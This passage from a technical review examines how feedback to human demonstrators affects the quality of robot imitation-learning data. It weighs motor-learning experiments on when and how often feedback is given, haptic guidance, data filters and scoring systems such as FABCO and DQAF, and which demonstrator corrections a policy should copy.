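Weighting can help when a few examples exist. In the earlier corridor example, feedback left only 27 near-miss frames in every 10,000. Each would have to count about 57 times to restore the share that such frames had without feedback. The policy would then depend heavily on what one or two people did in a few moments, including any mistakes. There would be almost no frames from farther off course to weight.

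Some software can create new examples. *PGDG* (2026) starts from a single demonstration and searches in simulation for other successful runs, including recoveries. This requires a simulator that represents the task well, which is hardest to build for the contacts and collisions that matter most for safety. Developers can also have people correct the policy while it runs, as Hu and colleagues did, but then the policy depends on a human demonstrator again.

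### The reply from those who favor feedback

Narayanan and colleagues object that filters find poor episodes only after operators have spent time recording them. Yu and colleagues' filter kept a third of the data, so people recorded three hours for each hour the policy used. CUPID also needs a trained policy, test runs on the robot and about as much computing as training. If advice after the first poor episode prevented the next fifty, it would take much less time and computing than filtering. Narayanan and colleagues have little evidence so far that feedback saves this effort, since only one of the three novices in their pilot study received the automated feedback.

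A filter may also miss an error that everyone makes. SCIZOR relies on most of the data being good, so if every novice approaches the cup too fast, it will treat the fast approach as normal. A warning based on the robot's limits doesn't depend on what other demonstrators did.

Demonstrators need a signal like this for limits they can't see. Someone using Hand2Robot might stand slightly too far away and record 20 demonstrations that the software then discards. A warning after the first could have saved the rest. Better hardware makes these limits less common but doesn't remove them. Maniformer calculates that letting a robot's shoulder shift by 15 cm, as a movable waist would, enlarges the cross-section of its reachable space by 3.4 to 5.5 times.

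Fixing the equipment can mean adding feedback for the demonstrator. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) notes that people who move a robot's arm directly can feel its joint limits and contact forces. They lose that feeling with remote control unless a device restores it, but most people in the paper's user study would still choose remote control for collecting data on a large scale. The Maniformer team itself suggests force-feedback exoskeletons for delicate contact work.

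Feedback can also use up operator time. In the Maniformer team's tests, people worked for an average of 62 minutes in front of a flat screen before reporting discomfort, but 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. The headset average excludes the two shortest sessions. A company that puts its operators in headsets to avoid discarding recordings could lose some of the saved time to breaks.

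## Does it matter whether feedback comes during the movement, after it, or is withdrawn?

Vibration can correct a demonstrator's movement while it is under way, while a colored path shown afterward gives the demonstrator time to study it before the next attempt. But the guidance hypothesis predicts that people will struggle most when the feedback that steered them most closely is withdrawn.

### Vibration during the motion, a colored path afterward

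Takahashi and colleagues tried both kinds on the peg task. In their method, FABCO (feasibility-aware behavior cloning from observation), the feasibility score described earlier controls both the vibration and the path's colors.

Fifteen people practiced for a minute and then recorded 30 peg demonstrations without feedback. They recorded 30 more with feedback. Five people had the vibration, five had the colored path and five had both. In a second task, they traced a circle on the table with the tip of the peg for five laps, and recorded this eight times in each condition. The main difficulty was speed, because people moved faster than the robot could. The robot succeeded if it finished all five laps and its path stayed within 30 mm of the demonstrated one.

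Takahashi and colleagues trained a separate policy on each person's recordings in each condition and ran it on the real robot:

| Feedback while recording | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration and colored path | 90% | 88% |
| Colored path only | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration only | 66% | 80% |
| None | 0% | 26.7% |

Every kind of feedback did much better than none, and the combination did best on both tasks, but the better single kind depended on the task. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that people can slow down as soon as the handle buzzes, whereas position errors are easier to correct after seeing where they happened. On the peg task, vibration alone produced the most feasible motions, but those motions varied more from one recording to the next, and the policies trained on them did worse. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that policies learn less from varied demonstrations.

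The contrast between the two tasks is less certain than the table suggests. Takahashi and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between vibration alone and the path alone on each task. But chance could easily produce gaps of this size, which were 33 successes against 39 out of 50 on the peg task (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.27) and 20 against 15 out of 25 on the circle task (p of about 0.22). Each group also had only five people, so a single person's policy could move a group's success rate by up to 20 points.

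The experiment also can't isolate the effect of timing, because the vibration and the display differ in more than when they reach the demonstrator. They use different senses and carry different amounts of information. The handle's vibration varies only in strength, while the display marks every point on the path and can show a separate score for each of the six components of position and orientation. Testing timing alone would require giving the same signal at two different times, for example by coloring the path live for one group and after the motion for another.

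Practice was one of two other things that changed along with the feedback, because everyone recorded without feedback first. It probably explains little of the gain, since people can't see whether a robot could follow their movements, and their scores were low in that first round. Without feedback they often moved outside the marked workspace on the peg task, so even a policy that copied them perfectly would often have failed.

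The other was a data filter. Before training the FABCO policies, the software ignored every step that scored below 0.7, and it dropped a whole recording if ten or more such steps came in a row. The no-feedback policies learned from everything. To see how much the filter contributed, Takahashi and colleagues took the recordings of the people who had both kinds of feedback and trained policies with and without it:

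| Recordings used | Peg, filtered | Peg, unfiltered | Circle, filtered | Circle, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| First half only | 76% | 32% | 64% | 36% |

When policies were trained on all the recordings, filtering out bad steps hardly mattered, so it can't explain the lead over no feedback. Filtering mattered much more when only the first half was used, because people were still learning to respond to the feedback. Without filtering, the first 15 peg recordings made with feedback gave 32% success, compared with 0% from 30 recordings made without it. On the circle task, the figures were 36% and 26.7%, a slight difference. Early in a session, then, discarding bad steps accounted for much of the benefit. Nobody applied the filter to the no-feedback recordings, which would have tested how much fixing the data helps without feedback to the demonstrator.

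The filter and the handle also used different thresholds. The handle vibrated only when the score fell to 0.3, so a step that scored 0.5 did not make it vibrate, but the software still ignored that step. Demonstrators who had only the vibration could not find out about these steps.

On the circle task, people who had only the vibration also reported significantly more effort and frustration, probably because they had to keep checking their speed. Even so, people who had both kinds of feedback tended to prefer the vibration.

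Here too, the success rates don't distinguish collisions from harmless failures. No participants recorded demonstrations again later without feedback from the handle and screen, so they may have learned how the robot moves, or only how to avoid triggering the handle's feedback.

### What people can do once live feedback is gone

Two recent motor learning experiments come closer to isolating timing, and both tested people without feedback. In the grip-force experiment by Akizuki and colleagues, everyone made twelve practice attempts, holding 100, 400 and then 250 grams of force for ten seconds each. The live and delayed groups saw the same trace for 30 seconds per attempt.

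A week later, with no trace to look at, the average error was 11.0 grams for people who had practiced with the live trace and 6.7 grams for people who had seen it afterward. The live-trace group was about as accurate as it had been before practice, which suggests that it had learned little but had not become worse. The delayed group's improvement also fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.073).

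Twelve attempts is very little practice compared with a demonstrator's working day. Li, Chalavi and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline GABA+ levels in areas associated with sensorimotor control*, trained people for much longer. They mainly studied whether brain chemistry predicts learning, but their behavioral results are directly relevant to the timing of feedback. Fifty-one people lay in a real or mock scanner and turned two dials, one with each hand, to make a cursor follow a moving dot. One dial moved the cursor sideways and the other moved it up and down. On most attempts, the hands had to turn at different speeds, in ratios of up to three to one.

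Half the participants saw their cursor move as they turned the dials. The others saw their path only after each attempt. They all made 960 training attempts over five days, and each day began and ended with ten attempts without feedback of any kind. The table gives the average distance from the target dot:

| | Live cursor | Path shown afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback, before any training | 7.87 | 7.89 |
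| With feedback, day 1 | 2.06 | 4.11 |
| Without feedback, end of day 1 | 4.58 | 4.10 |
| With feedback, day 5 | 0.84 | 1.80 |
| Without feedback, start of day 5 | 3.88 | 2.64 |
| Without feedback, end of day 5 | 3.46 | 1.92 |

People who saw a live cursor always did better while they had it than people who saw their path afterward. On the last day, their error was less than half the other group's. But when the cursor was removed, their error roughly quadrupled, while the other group's barely changed. The live-cursor group had clearly come to depend on the cursor, but it had also learned, because its error without feedback had more than halved since the first test.

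After one day of training, the two groups did not differ significantly when tested without feedback. A difference emerged over the following days. A company that tries a live overlay for an afternoon and then tests people without it might therefore find no problem.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test favored people who had trained without a live cursor, because they were used to moving without one. The grip-force test had the same bias. These results therefore can't show whether the groups trained with live feedback had neglected their own sense of movement or were unused to the new conditions. Either way, a demonstrator's recordings will get worse if the overlay fails halfway through a shift.

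Both tasks also left people with very little information once the feedback was gone, because they had to judge a squeeze or the turn of a dial by feel. A demonstrator whose ghost arm disappears can still see the gripper, the peg and the obstacle, so the drop in performance should be smaller. How much smaller depends on whether the demonstrator can see what the lost feedback described.

### How often is a separate question from when

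Advice to withhold feedback can refer to timing, which is when someone receives feedback on an attempt, or to frequency, which is the share of attempts on which they receive any. Frequency can change while timing stays the same. For example, a handle could vibrate during every run or every second run, and a screen could show the path after every run or every fifth run. Akizuki and colleagues and Li and colleagues gave feedback on every practice attempt and changed only the timing, so their results don't show that demonstrators should receive feedback less often.

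In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) instead gave all feedback during the movement and varied how often people received it. Twenty blindfolded people learned to hit a target with a looping arm movement, similar to a hook punch in boxing. Sensors measured their elbow and shoulder angles, and a tone grew louder as these departed from the target pattern. An error of 10 degrees produced a tone 20 decibels above the quietest sound the person could hear. Ten people heard the tone on all 100 practice movements, and the other ten heard it on every second one.

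People who had practiced half the time in silence did worse without the tone than people who had practiced with constant feedback, both immediately and on the next day. The guidance hypothesis predicts the opposite, and the silent test should have favored people who were used to silence. Constant feedback also did not make the movements more variable, contrary to the overcorrection argument. The difference in error was only just statistically significant, and the groups were small.

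Fujii and colleagues suspect that the movement was complex enough for people to need as much help as possible. It may also matter that the participants couldn't see their arms and apparently relied mainly on the tone to follow an unfamiliar pattern. Someone recording without a robot similarly depends on feedback about the robot's joint limits, so withholding it on half the runs would mostly deprive them of information.

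Far more experiments have tested feedback given after the movement. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterward or on a delayed test. They also found no sign of the reversal that textbooks describe, in which people who receive less feedback do worse in practice and better later.

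This result is weak evidence that frequency is irrelevant, because the pooled experiments tested far too few people to detect an effect of a realistic size. For example, the preregistered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* estimated the effect of reducing feedback at 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The guidance hypothesis predicts such an increase, but this one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

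The analysis included 37 studies and 1,145 people, or about 31 people per study. If the true effect on a delayed test is 0.21 standard deviations, an experiment that splits 31 people into two groups would find a significant difference only about 9% of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would take around 356 people in each group. None of the classic feedback experiments was close to that size, so the agreements and disagreements among their results may be mostly due to chance.

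One of the larger recent experiments tested a faded feedback schedule like those recommended for demonstrators. McKay (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, had 72 people putt golf balls from behind a screen that hid where each ball stopped. Half the participants learned the results of all 50 practice putts, while the rest learned the results of 25, more of them early in practice than late. The groups' putting did not differ significantly the next day, at either the practiced distance or a longer one.

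An earlier review by Marschall and colleagues may explain why the experiments conflict. They concluded that the reversal appears only with particular laboratory tasks, extensive practice and learning in which people adjust a single quantity, such as duration, within a movement they already know. That describes learning to push a slide in exactly 550 ms, but not learning to carry a peg around an obstacle. They also point out that if less feedback does no harm, trainers needn't give it after every attempt, which could help a robotics company if each round of feedback takes up a trainer's time.

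These findings weaken the case for fading feedback. The earlier prediction that demonstrators would detect their own errors best after faded training rests on an effect that is small, if it exists. The evidence that live feedback creates dependence is stronger, but it comes from experiments on when feedback is given, and none of them tested whether fading a live signal prevents that dependence.

### Letting people choose

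Akizuki and colleagues also let a third group choose, before each attempt, whether to see the trace live or afterward. Without being told to, these people chose the live trace less often as they practiced, on 61% of attempts in the first block, 45% in the second and 29% in the third. A week later their error was 5.2 grams, about the same as that of people who had always seen the trace afterward.

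In a second experiment, 17 people chose between live and delayed feedback, and 17 others received the same sequence without choosing it. A week later, the error was 4.9 grams for those who chose and 8.6 grams for the others. This difference, about 1.3 standard deviations, is suspiciously large for such a small change in procedure.

Meta-analyses disagree about how much learners benefit from having choices during practice. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning*, combined 29 studies and found that choosing when to receive feedback improved later performance by 0.63 standard deviations. They detected publication bias in the results of those later tests but did not correct the reported average for it. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature*, covered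 choices of all kinds. Correcting for bias lowered their estimate from 0.44 to about 0.11, and only published experiments showed a benefit. St Germain et al. (2023), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, report no benefit.

The corrected estimate deserves more weight because Wang and colleagues' own tests point to the same bias. Letting demonstrators switch an overlay off probably won't help them learn much more. The switch may still be worth including, because it is easy to add and people in the grip-force experiment used it sensibly.

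### Forces that guide the hand or push it away

Surgical robots allow a withdrawal test that looks much more like demonstrating. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the robot's instruments follow, as in teleoperation. The handles have motors, so an experimenter can make them push back.

Coad, Okamura and colleagues (2017), in *Training in divergent and convergent force fields during 6-DOF teleoperation*, had people practice moving pegs with such a system. When people strayed from the ideal path, the handles pulled one group's hands back toward it and pushed another group's hands further away, which is known as error amplification. A third group felt no added force. The groups differed in some ways during training, but not significantly by the end.

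Oquendo, Coad and colleagues (2023), in *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification*, used a harder task in virtual reality. Surgical novices had to move a ring along a curved wire without touching the wire, passing the ring from one hand to the other halfway. In the guidance group, one force pushed the ring toward its ideal position and a twisting force turned it toward its ideal angle. Both grew stronger as the error increased. In the error-amplifying group, both forces pushed the ring away from the ideal. Thirty-eight people finished the experiment, with 75 training attempts over four days and a fifth day with no added force.

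The group with guiding forces did best on every day of training but worst on the last day. The measure was completion time multiplied by the total error in position and angle, so people could not improve their score merely by rushing or slowing down. The guided group was significantly worse than the group that had trained without forces (p = 0.034). The group that had trained with error amplification had the best average, but not significantly so.

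Oquendo and colleagues scored only the last five of the 20 attempts on the final day. The guided group was still behind after 15 attempts without help, which is hard to explain as momentary surprise at losing the guidance. However, the groups did not differ significantly on any measure in how much people improved from their first attempts, so the evidence for dependence on guidance is fairly weak.

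People who began with a poor combination of speed and accuracy seemed to benefit from the guiding forces, while those who began well ended up performing worse than the poor starters. Oquendo and colleagues think skilled people may use guidance to complete the task, while less skilled people may use it to learn. A collection site that gives every operator the same assistance might therefore be holding back its best ones.

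Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016), in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, found a similar pattern when 27 people traced a curve on a screen with a motorized stylus. The guided and error-amplified groups felt a force only when they strayed outside a narrow band around the curve. A day after practice, the error-amplified group traced more accurately than the guided group, but neither differed significantly from a group that had felt no force.

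During practice, the guided group took 9.6 seconds per trace, while people without forces took 16.4 seconds and were about equally accurate. Williams and colleagues suggest that the guided people paid less attention to accuracy because they knew the stylus would keep them on the line. A demonstrator who trusts a system to prevent errors might also speed up, and a policy trained on those demonstrations would then learn to move fast beside an obstacle.

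Error amplification can provide the recovery examples that clean demonstrations lack, because it constantly drives people off the path and makes them return, but a policy that copied their commands might correct too hard. During practice, the error-amplified group in the tracing experiment strayed more than twice as far as the others, and their corrections had to overcome a force that a robot running alone would not encounter. The noise in Laskey and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem because it has no consistent direction for the demonstrator to push against.

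*Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter, 2015) compared two kinds of steering guidance in a driving simulator with 32 people. A motorized steering wheel either guided them continuously or pushed only when the car strayed beyond a tolerance. Both methods prevented large errors. Continuous guidance led to better driving overall and more satisfied drivers, but it left short-lived aftereffects that the other method did not.

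This is some of the best evidence for making a handle vibrate only when the peg is close to the obstacle. Preventing large errors matters more for safety than reducing the average error, and guidance near a limit prevented them without leaving aftereffects. The evidence doesn't settle whether demonstrators would start to wait for the warning, because the aftereffects in the simulator were brief and a habit of waiting might take weeks to form.

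Guidance can sometimes help people learn. *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level* (2010) describes an earlier experiment in which guidance from a robotic steering wheel improved short-term learning, in contrast to several studies of other tasks. Drivers must time each turn to suit the road ahead, and they may learn this more easily by feeling a good turn than by making bad ones.

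### What carries over to demonstrators

Most feedback for demonstrators informs them without moving their hands. A survey of driver assistance, *The effect of haptic support systems on driver performance*, makes a similar distinction between vibration warnings and continuous guiding forces. Warnings generally made drivers react faster but could annoy them, whereas guiding forces improved driving but could leave aftereffects. So the results from surgical consoles shouldn't count heavily against a vibrating handle or a red ghost arm. They are more relevant to a frame worn on the arm that would resist motions the robot can't follow, which Takahashi and colleagues suggest as one way to improve FABCO.

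Dependence should also vary with what the feedback is about. The guidance hypothesis assumes that people can sense the relevant information themselves but may neglect it. Someone squeezing a cylinder can feel the force, and someone carrying a peg can see the obstacle. But a person recording with a hand-held gripper can't sense how close an absent robot's elbow is to its limit. Feedback about the elbow therefore gives them no sense to neglect, and they may remember what they learn from it, such as to approach the shelf from the left. A proximity alarm, by contrast, partly replaces watching for obstacles. If this is right, people are most likely to become dependent on obstacle warnings, which matter most for preventing collisions.

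Bilal and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test, although they didn't design it as one. Once the feedback was gone, people who had used the live overlay completed more of their demonstrations than people who had watched playback after each motion. This is the opposite of the grip-force result. However, the overlay marked joint limits while the playback only repeated the motion, so the difference may come from the feedback's content rather than its timing. The result still fits the idea that people can retain what they learned about a robot from live feedback.

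For a company that always keeps its feedback on, the bimanual experiment favors live feedback. Even after five days, the people with the live cursor had less than half the error of the others as long as they could see it. How often would the feedback have to be missing before this advantage disappeared? Let q be the share of attempts without feedback. Using the figures from the end of training, the average error would be

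0.84(1 − q) + 3.46q for people trained with the live cursor, and

1.80(1 − q) + 1.92q for people who saw their path afterward.

The two are equal when q is about 0.38, so live training would give the lower average error unless feedback was missing from more than about 38% of recordings. This threshold would differ for a robot task. It would probably be higher if demonstrators could see their own movement, because their error should then rise less when feedback is missing. The people in this experiment could not see their movement once the cursor was gone.

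If the feedback will be off during recording, the safest inference is that demonstrators should do much of their practice without it too. The guidance hypothesis and the rival specificity hypothesis both support this, though they explain its benefit differently. The pooled evidence doesn't show whether trainers should remove the feedback gradually or all at once.

If a sensor fails only occasionally, say for 2% of recordings, the live group's average error in this example rises only from 0.84 to 0.89. But the recordings made during the outage have about four times the usual error, and behavior cloning copies them along with the rest. A company can avoid this at little expense by having its software log when the feedback was working, so that someone can check or discard the recordings made without it.

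## Which of a demonstrator's corrections should a policy learn?

Anyone who checks recordings before training has to decide which of the demonstrator's corrections are worth copying. A demonstrator who drops a block and picks it up again has made a mistake, but the recording also shows how to recover from it. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Policies in Sun and colleagues' simulation learned best from nearly identical demonstrations, while Huang and colleagues got more robust policies by having someone disturb the demonstrator.

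### Consistent actions in varied states

Variety in the states demonstrators visit is different from variety in what they do there. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, trace a policy's drift away from the demonstrated states to two causes. The first is action divergence, the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same state. The second is transition diversity, which is how much the next state varies after the same action in the same state, for instance because an object slides unpredictably. Their bound on the drift weights each mismatch by the number of steps left, so a mismatch at the start of a 100-step task counts ten times as much as one with ten steps left.

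Nobody can calculate action divergence before training a policy, so Belkhale and colleagues also derive two properties of the recordings themselves. These are action consistency, which is high when demonstrators act similarly in the same state, and state diversity, which is high when the recordings include many different states. To measure both, software groups each recorded state with all others within a distance ε of it. Action variance is the average squared difference between an action and the mean action in its group, so a low value means high consistency. State similarity is the average group size as a share of the dataset, so a low value means high diversity.

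A dataset can have both properties, because consistency compares only actions taken in the same state. Suppose the peg from the earlier example strays up to 10 mm to either side of its path, and the demonstrator always moves it back at a speed of twice the error per second. The states vary, but every command follows the same rule. Now suppose that in every recording the peg reaches the same point in front of the obstacle, where half the demonstrators move it left and half move it right, all at 10 mm/s. The states are identical, and the action variance is 100 mm²/s². Behavior cloning with a squared error would learn the average sideways command, which is zero, and drive the peg straight into the obstacle, even though every demonstration avoided it.

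Belkhale and colleagues tested the distinction with a scripted demonstrator that steered a point past an obstacle to a target. They added random noise either to the movement, so that the recorded commands stayed correct, or to the commands themselves. Both kinds of noise gave the same variety of states. At the highest noise level, and with little noise during the test, the policies succeeded this often:

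| Source of variety | 10 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the movement | 100% | 100% |
| Noise in the commands | 88.3% | 86.7% |

Visiting more states therefore helped as long as the demonstrator still responded correctly in them. This fits Laskey and colleagues' results with added noise.

Too much variety can still spread a small dataset thin. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, 200 demonstrations gave 55.7% success at the lowest level of movement noise, 69.7% at twice that level and 31.3% at eight times. A formula in the same paper explains the drop. Suppose a policy copes with any state that lies within ε of a recorded one in each of its d components, and the noise has standard deviation σ. If N recordings pass through a given state, the chance that the policy's next state lies close enough to one of theirs is

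1 − [1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d]^N,

where erf is the error function from statistics. The peg's state has six components. With 30 recordings and σ equal to ε, the chance is about 45%. If σ doubles, it falls to about 1.3%, and the demonstrator would need some 1,350 recordings to restore it. Feedback that reduces variation could therefore help most when a company has few recordings.

The measures work less well on human data. Belkhale and colleagues applied them to demonstrations of the nut task from operators of differing skill. Policies trained on data from the best of three groups succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 2% for the worst group, yet the two groups had almost the same action variance (0.062 and 0.061). They suspect that the weaker operators gripped different parts of the nut, which a comparison of single steps misses. Action variance can also make a demonstrator who never does the same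 thing twice appear perfectly consistent, because a state with no neighbors contributes zero variance.

### Showing demonstrators how well they match a policy

Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, gave people live feedback on consistency. They first trained five networks on one skilled person's demonstrations. When a new person demonstrated the task, the software compared each action with the networks' prediction. It also measured how much the five predictions differed, as a sign of how unfamiliar the state was. The compatibility of an action was

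1 − min(squared difference from the prediction / λ, 1) in a familiar state, and

1 in an unfamiliar state.

With λ = 0.35, a squared difference of 0.07 scores 0.8, and anything from 0.35 upward scores zero.

Each person watched five examples in the skilled person's style and then demonstrated the task. During the demonstration, an indicator showed green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the actions scored zero, the software rejected the demonstration and replayed its three worst stretches, along with a similar demonstration from the original data. Gandhi and colleagues added the accepted demonstrations to the original ones and retrained the policy.

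| Task | Original policy | New data without feedback | Same data, filtered by compatibility | New data with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a round peg (simulated, 16 people) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated, 4 people) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg from pan to plate (real robot, 4 people) | 60% | 30% | Not reported | 85% |

The 25-point gain on the egg task came from only five new demonstrations per person. Without feedback, people tilted the pan sideways, whereas the original demonstrator had tilted it forward, and the resulting policies mixed the two motions and failed. Filtering out bad demonstrations hardly helped in simulation, which suggests that the feedback led people to record better ones. However, everyone in the egg and hammer experiments recorded without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the gain. People also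 received the examples, the colored indicator and the replay together, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

The rule for unfamiliar states is especially relevant to recovery. If a demonstrator knocks the pan off course, the careless movement starts in a familiar state and turns the indicator red, but the correction that follows takes place in an unfamiliar state, so the indicator shows green. The score therefore separates a mistake from the recovery after it, which a simple measure of consistency would not do. However, any action in an unfamiliar state gets the highest score, including a jerk toward the obstacle. And if the mistake fills more than 5% of the demonstration, the software rejects the recovery along with it.

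Gandhi and colleagues also worried that constant feedback might discourage people from correcting a robot. In a small follow-up, people watched a policy run and took over when it got stuck. Those with feedback intervened about as often as those without. Success rose for three of the four operators in the results and fell by 10 points for the fourth, and the average was 25.7% either way.

A compatibility score also measures new demonstrations against the original demonstrator's, as Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge. If that person usually passes 10 mm from a glass, a more careful newcomer who leaves 50 mm may get red feedback marking the demonstration as incompatible.

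### What policies copy from a detour

Gandhi and colleagues studied conflicting ways of doing a task. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* includes a test of a more common problem, unnecessary movement. A robot picked up and placed one block with its right arm, then another with its left. The Maniformer team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. The demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer on average than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

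| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path, demonstrations | 0.83 m | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 1.04 m |
| Wrist path, policy | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 1.13 m |
| Jerk, demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk, policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time until the policy's final release | 25.3 s | 28.6 s | 29.5 s | 32.6 s |

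The policies reproduced about 90% of the path length added between the cleanest and the most contaminated dataset, but only 45% of the added jerk. They smoothed out abrupt movements but still followed longer paths. The policy trained on the most contaminated dataset needed 29% more time than the one trained on the cleanest.

The policies' successive predictions also disagreed more. With clean data, the speed at the start of each new sequence of commands differed from the speed in the previous one by 36% on average. With 20% detours, the difference was already 58%, although the policy's jerk had barely changed. The Maniformer team suspects that pauses and disturbances pair the same state with conflicting actions, the inconsistency that Belkhale and colleagues describe.

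Some of the team's results on data quality come from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences between policies. Chance is a less likely explanation for the main finding, because path length increased steadily across all four datasets. The team didn't count collisions, and a slower robot on a longer path isn't necessarily more dangerous. But the finding affects which measurements a coach should show demonstrators. If policies copy path length more faithfully than jerk, telling demonstrators only to move smoothly will leave most of the problem uncorrected.

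### Scores that discourage recovery

Narayanan and colleagues at Siemens call their scoring and advice system DQAF, for Data Quality Assessment and Feedback. Its score combines four measurements:

- *Limit-hitting:* the share of the episode in which commands lie close to their minimum or maximum.
- *Jerk:* log[(T³/v²) × ∫|jerk|² dt], where T is the length of the episode and v is its top speed.
- *Gripper switching:* the number of times per second that the gripper command changes between open and closed.
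- *Stalling:* the share of steps in which the command is almost zero.

The software converts each of the four measurements into a subscore between 0 and 1, takes a weighted average and multiplies it by ten. Path length isn't one of the measurements, so a smooth detour lowers the score only by increasing the duration used in the jerk formula.

A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, tracks progress separately. Every 2.5 seconds it receives recent camera frames, an ordered list of subtasks and captioned images from an expert's run. It names the current subtask i and estimates the percentage c of it that is complete. With L subtasks, overall progress is

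p = (100/L) × [(i − 1) + c/100].

Another language model turns the measurements and the progress record into written advice on what failed, when, and what to change. After several failed handovers, for example, its advice to the operator was to grasp the object at its far edge, leaving room for the other hand to take it.

DQAF detected failures fairly well. Among 100 episodes that an expert had also reviewed, it caught 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of the 72 successes. The failures it missed were mostly ones where something blocked the camera or the deviation was subtle. This validation does not show that DQAF's 0–10 score predicts which successful episodes make good training data.

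The pilot study can't show that either, because Narayanan and colleagues trained no policy. Three novices took part, and only one received feedback on the handover task. That operator averaged 1.4 major errors per episode, while the other two averaged 2.0 and 2.9. However, DQAF provided the feedback and also identified the errors used to grade the operators, whose episodes counted as successful if they had three or fewer errors. Individual skill could also explain the difference, since only one person received feedback.

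Suppose an operator drops an object halfway through carrying it, then picks it up again. If the task has four subtasks (reach, grasp, carry and release), progress falls from 62.5 before the drop to 12.5 when the operator is halfway through reaching again. DQAF treats a sustained fall in progress or repeated backtracking as an anomaly, and its instructions for writing advice give high priority to the causes of backtracking. The anomaly doesn't directly affect the 0–10 score, which uses only the four measurements above. But picking the object up again adds two gripper switches, from two to four in a simple episode, and this can lower the score. An operator who follows the advice will learn to avoid drops, which is sensible, but a company that keeps only high-scoring episodes could also lose its few examples of recovery.

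Games give demonstrators a different incentive. *RoboCade* (Mirchandani, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turned remote robot control into an online game with a time limit, sound effects, badges and a public leaderboard. In one task, players scan toy groceries against a receipt, and a successful scan sets off a beep and virtual confetti. The game rewards people for finishing tasks and playing more often, and its points don't depend on how the robot moves. A player who drops a toy milk carton can pick it up without losing points, as long as time remains. Slowing down beside an obstacle uses up time, so the limit may discourage caution.

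Mirchandani and colleagues trained policies for three practical tasks on 80 or 150 ordinary demonstrations, with or without 200 more from related games. Adding the game data raised success by 56 percentage points on scanning a bottle and by 16 points each on arranging a desk and packing a box. Game data can therefore be useful, but the policies trained with it also had far more demonstrations. Without a policy trained on 200 extra demonstrations from an ordinary interface, we can't tell whether the game improved the data or only made people more willing to supply it. In a separate study with 18 novices, people found the game more enjoyable and completed more tasks.

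Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that players could in future earn points for high-quality motion. If the points came from a measure of steady progress, such as the one some filters apply after recording, players would lose points for a regrasp that now only slows them down.

### A test for keeping a correction

The Maniformer team recommends keeping the extra movements that a task requires, such as leaning to see a target or avoiding an obstacle, and leaving out repeated corrections caused by lag, awkward controls or joint limits. The work on recovery adds that an example is useful only if the policy needs it. Together, these points suggest that a policy should learn a correction if the demonstrator was responding to something in the task and the policy is likely to reach the same state when it runs alone.

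| Correction | Response to the task? | State the policy is likely to reach? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wobble caused by lag | No | Seldom for the same reason | Leave it out and reduce the lag |
| Regrasp of a dropped object | Yes | Yes, if the policy sometimes drops things | Keep the return and the new grasp |
| Swerve away from an obstacle | Yes | Yes, if the policy can drift toward it | Keep it |

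When the video is late, the operator is still steering toward the target as the gripper passes it, so the gripper overshoots and has to come back. The recording pairs the target position with "keep moving right" and, a moment later on the way back, with "keep moving left". A policy that receives only the position therefore gets two opposite commands for the same state. The policy may also overshoot through its own errors, and an example of a direct return would then help it. A wobble can look like such a recovery, but it is a bad example because each command responds to where the gripper was earlier.

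Control settings can cause a similar wobble. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), an operator whose controller had a scaling factor of 2 reached the target area faster but overshot and oscillated while lining up, straying sideways by 6.5 mm (root mean square). With a factor of 0.5, operators' corrections succeeded more often and took fewer attempts. Since changing a setting reduced the overshoot, the task can't have required it.

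When a demonstrator drops an object and regrasps it, developers can cut the poor grasp that caused the drop and keep the return to the object as a good example, because behavior cloning learns from individual steps. If the policy predicts eight commands at a time, they also have to remove the seven starting points just before the cut, since those sequences would run into the deleted part. The cause of the drop matters little. Even if a slow gripper was to blame, a policy that drops an object for some other reason will also have to pick it up from the table.

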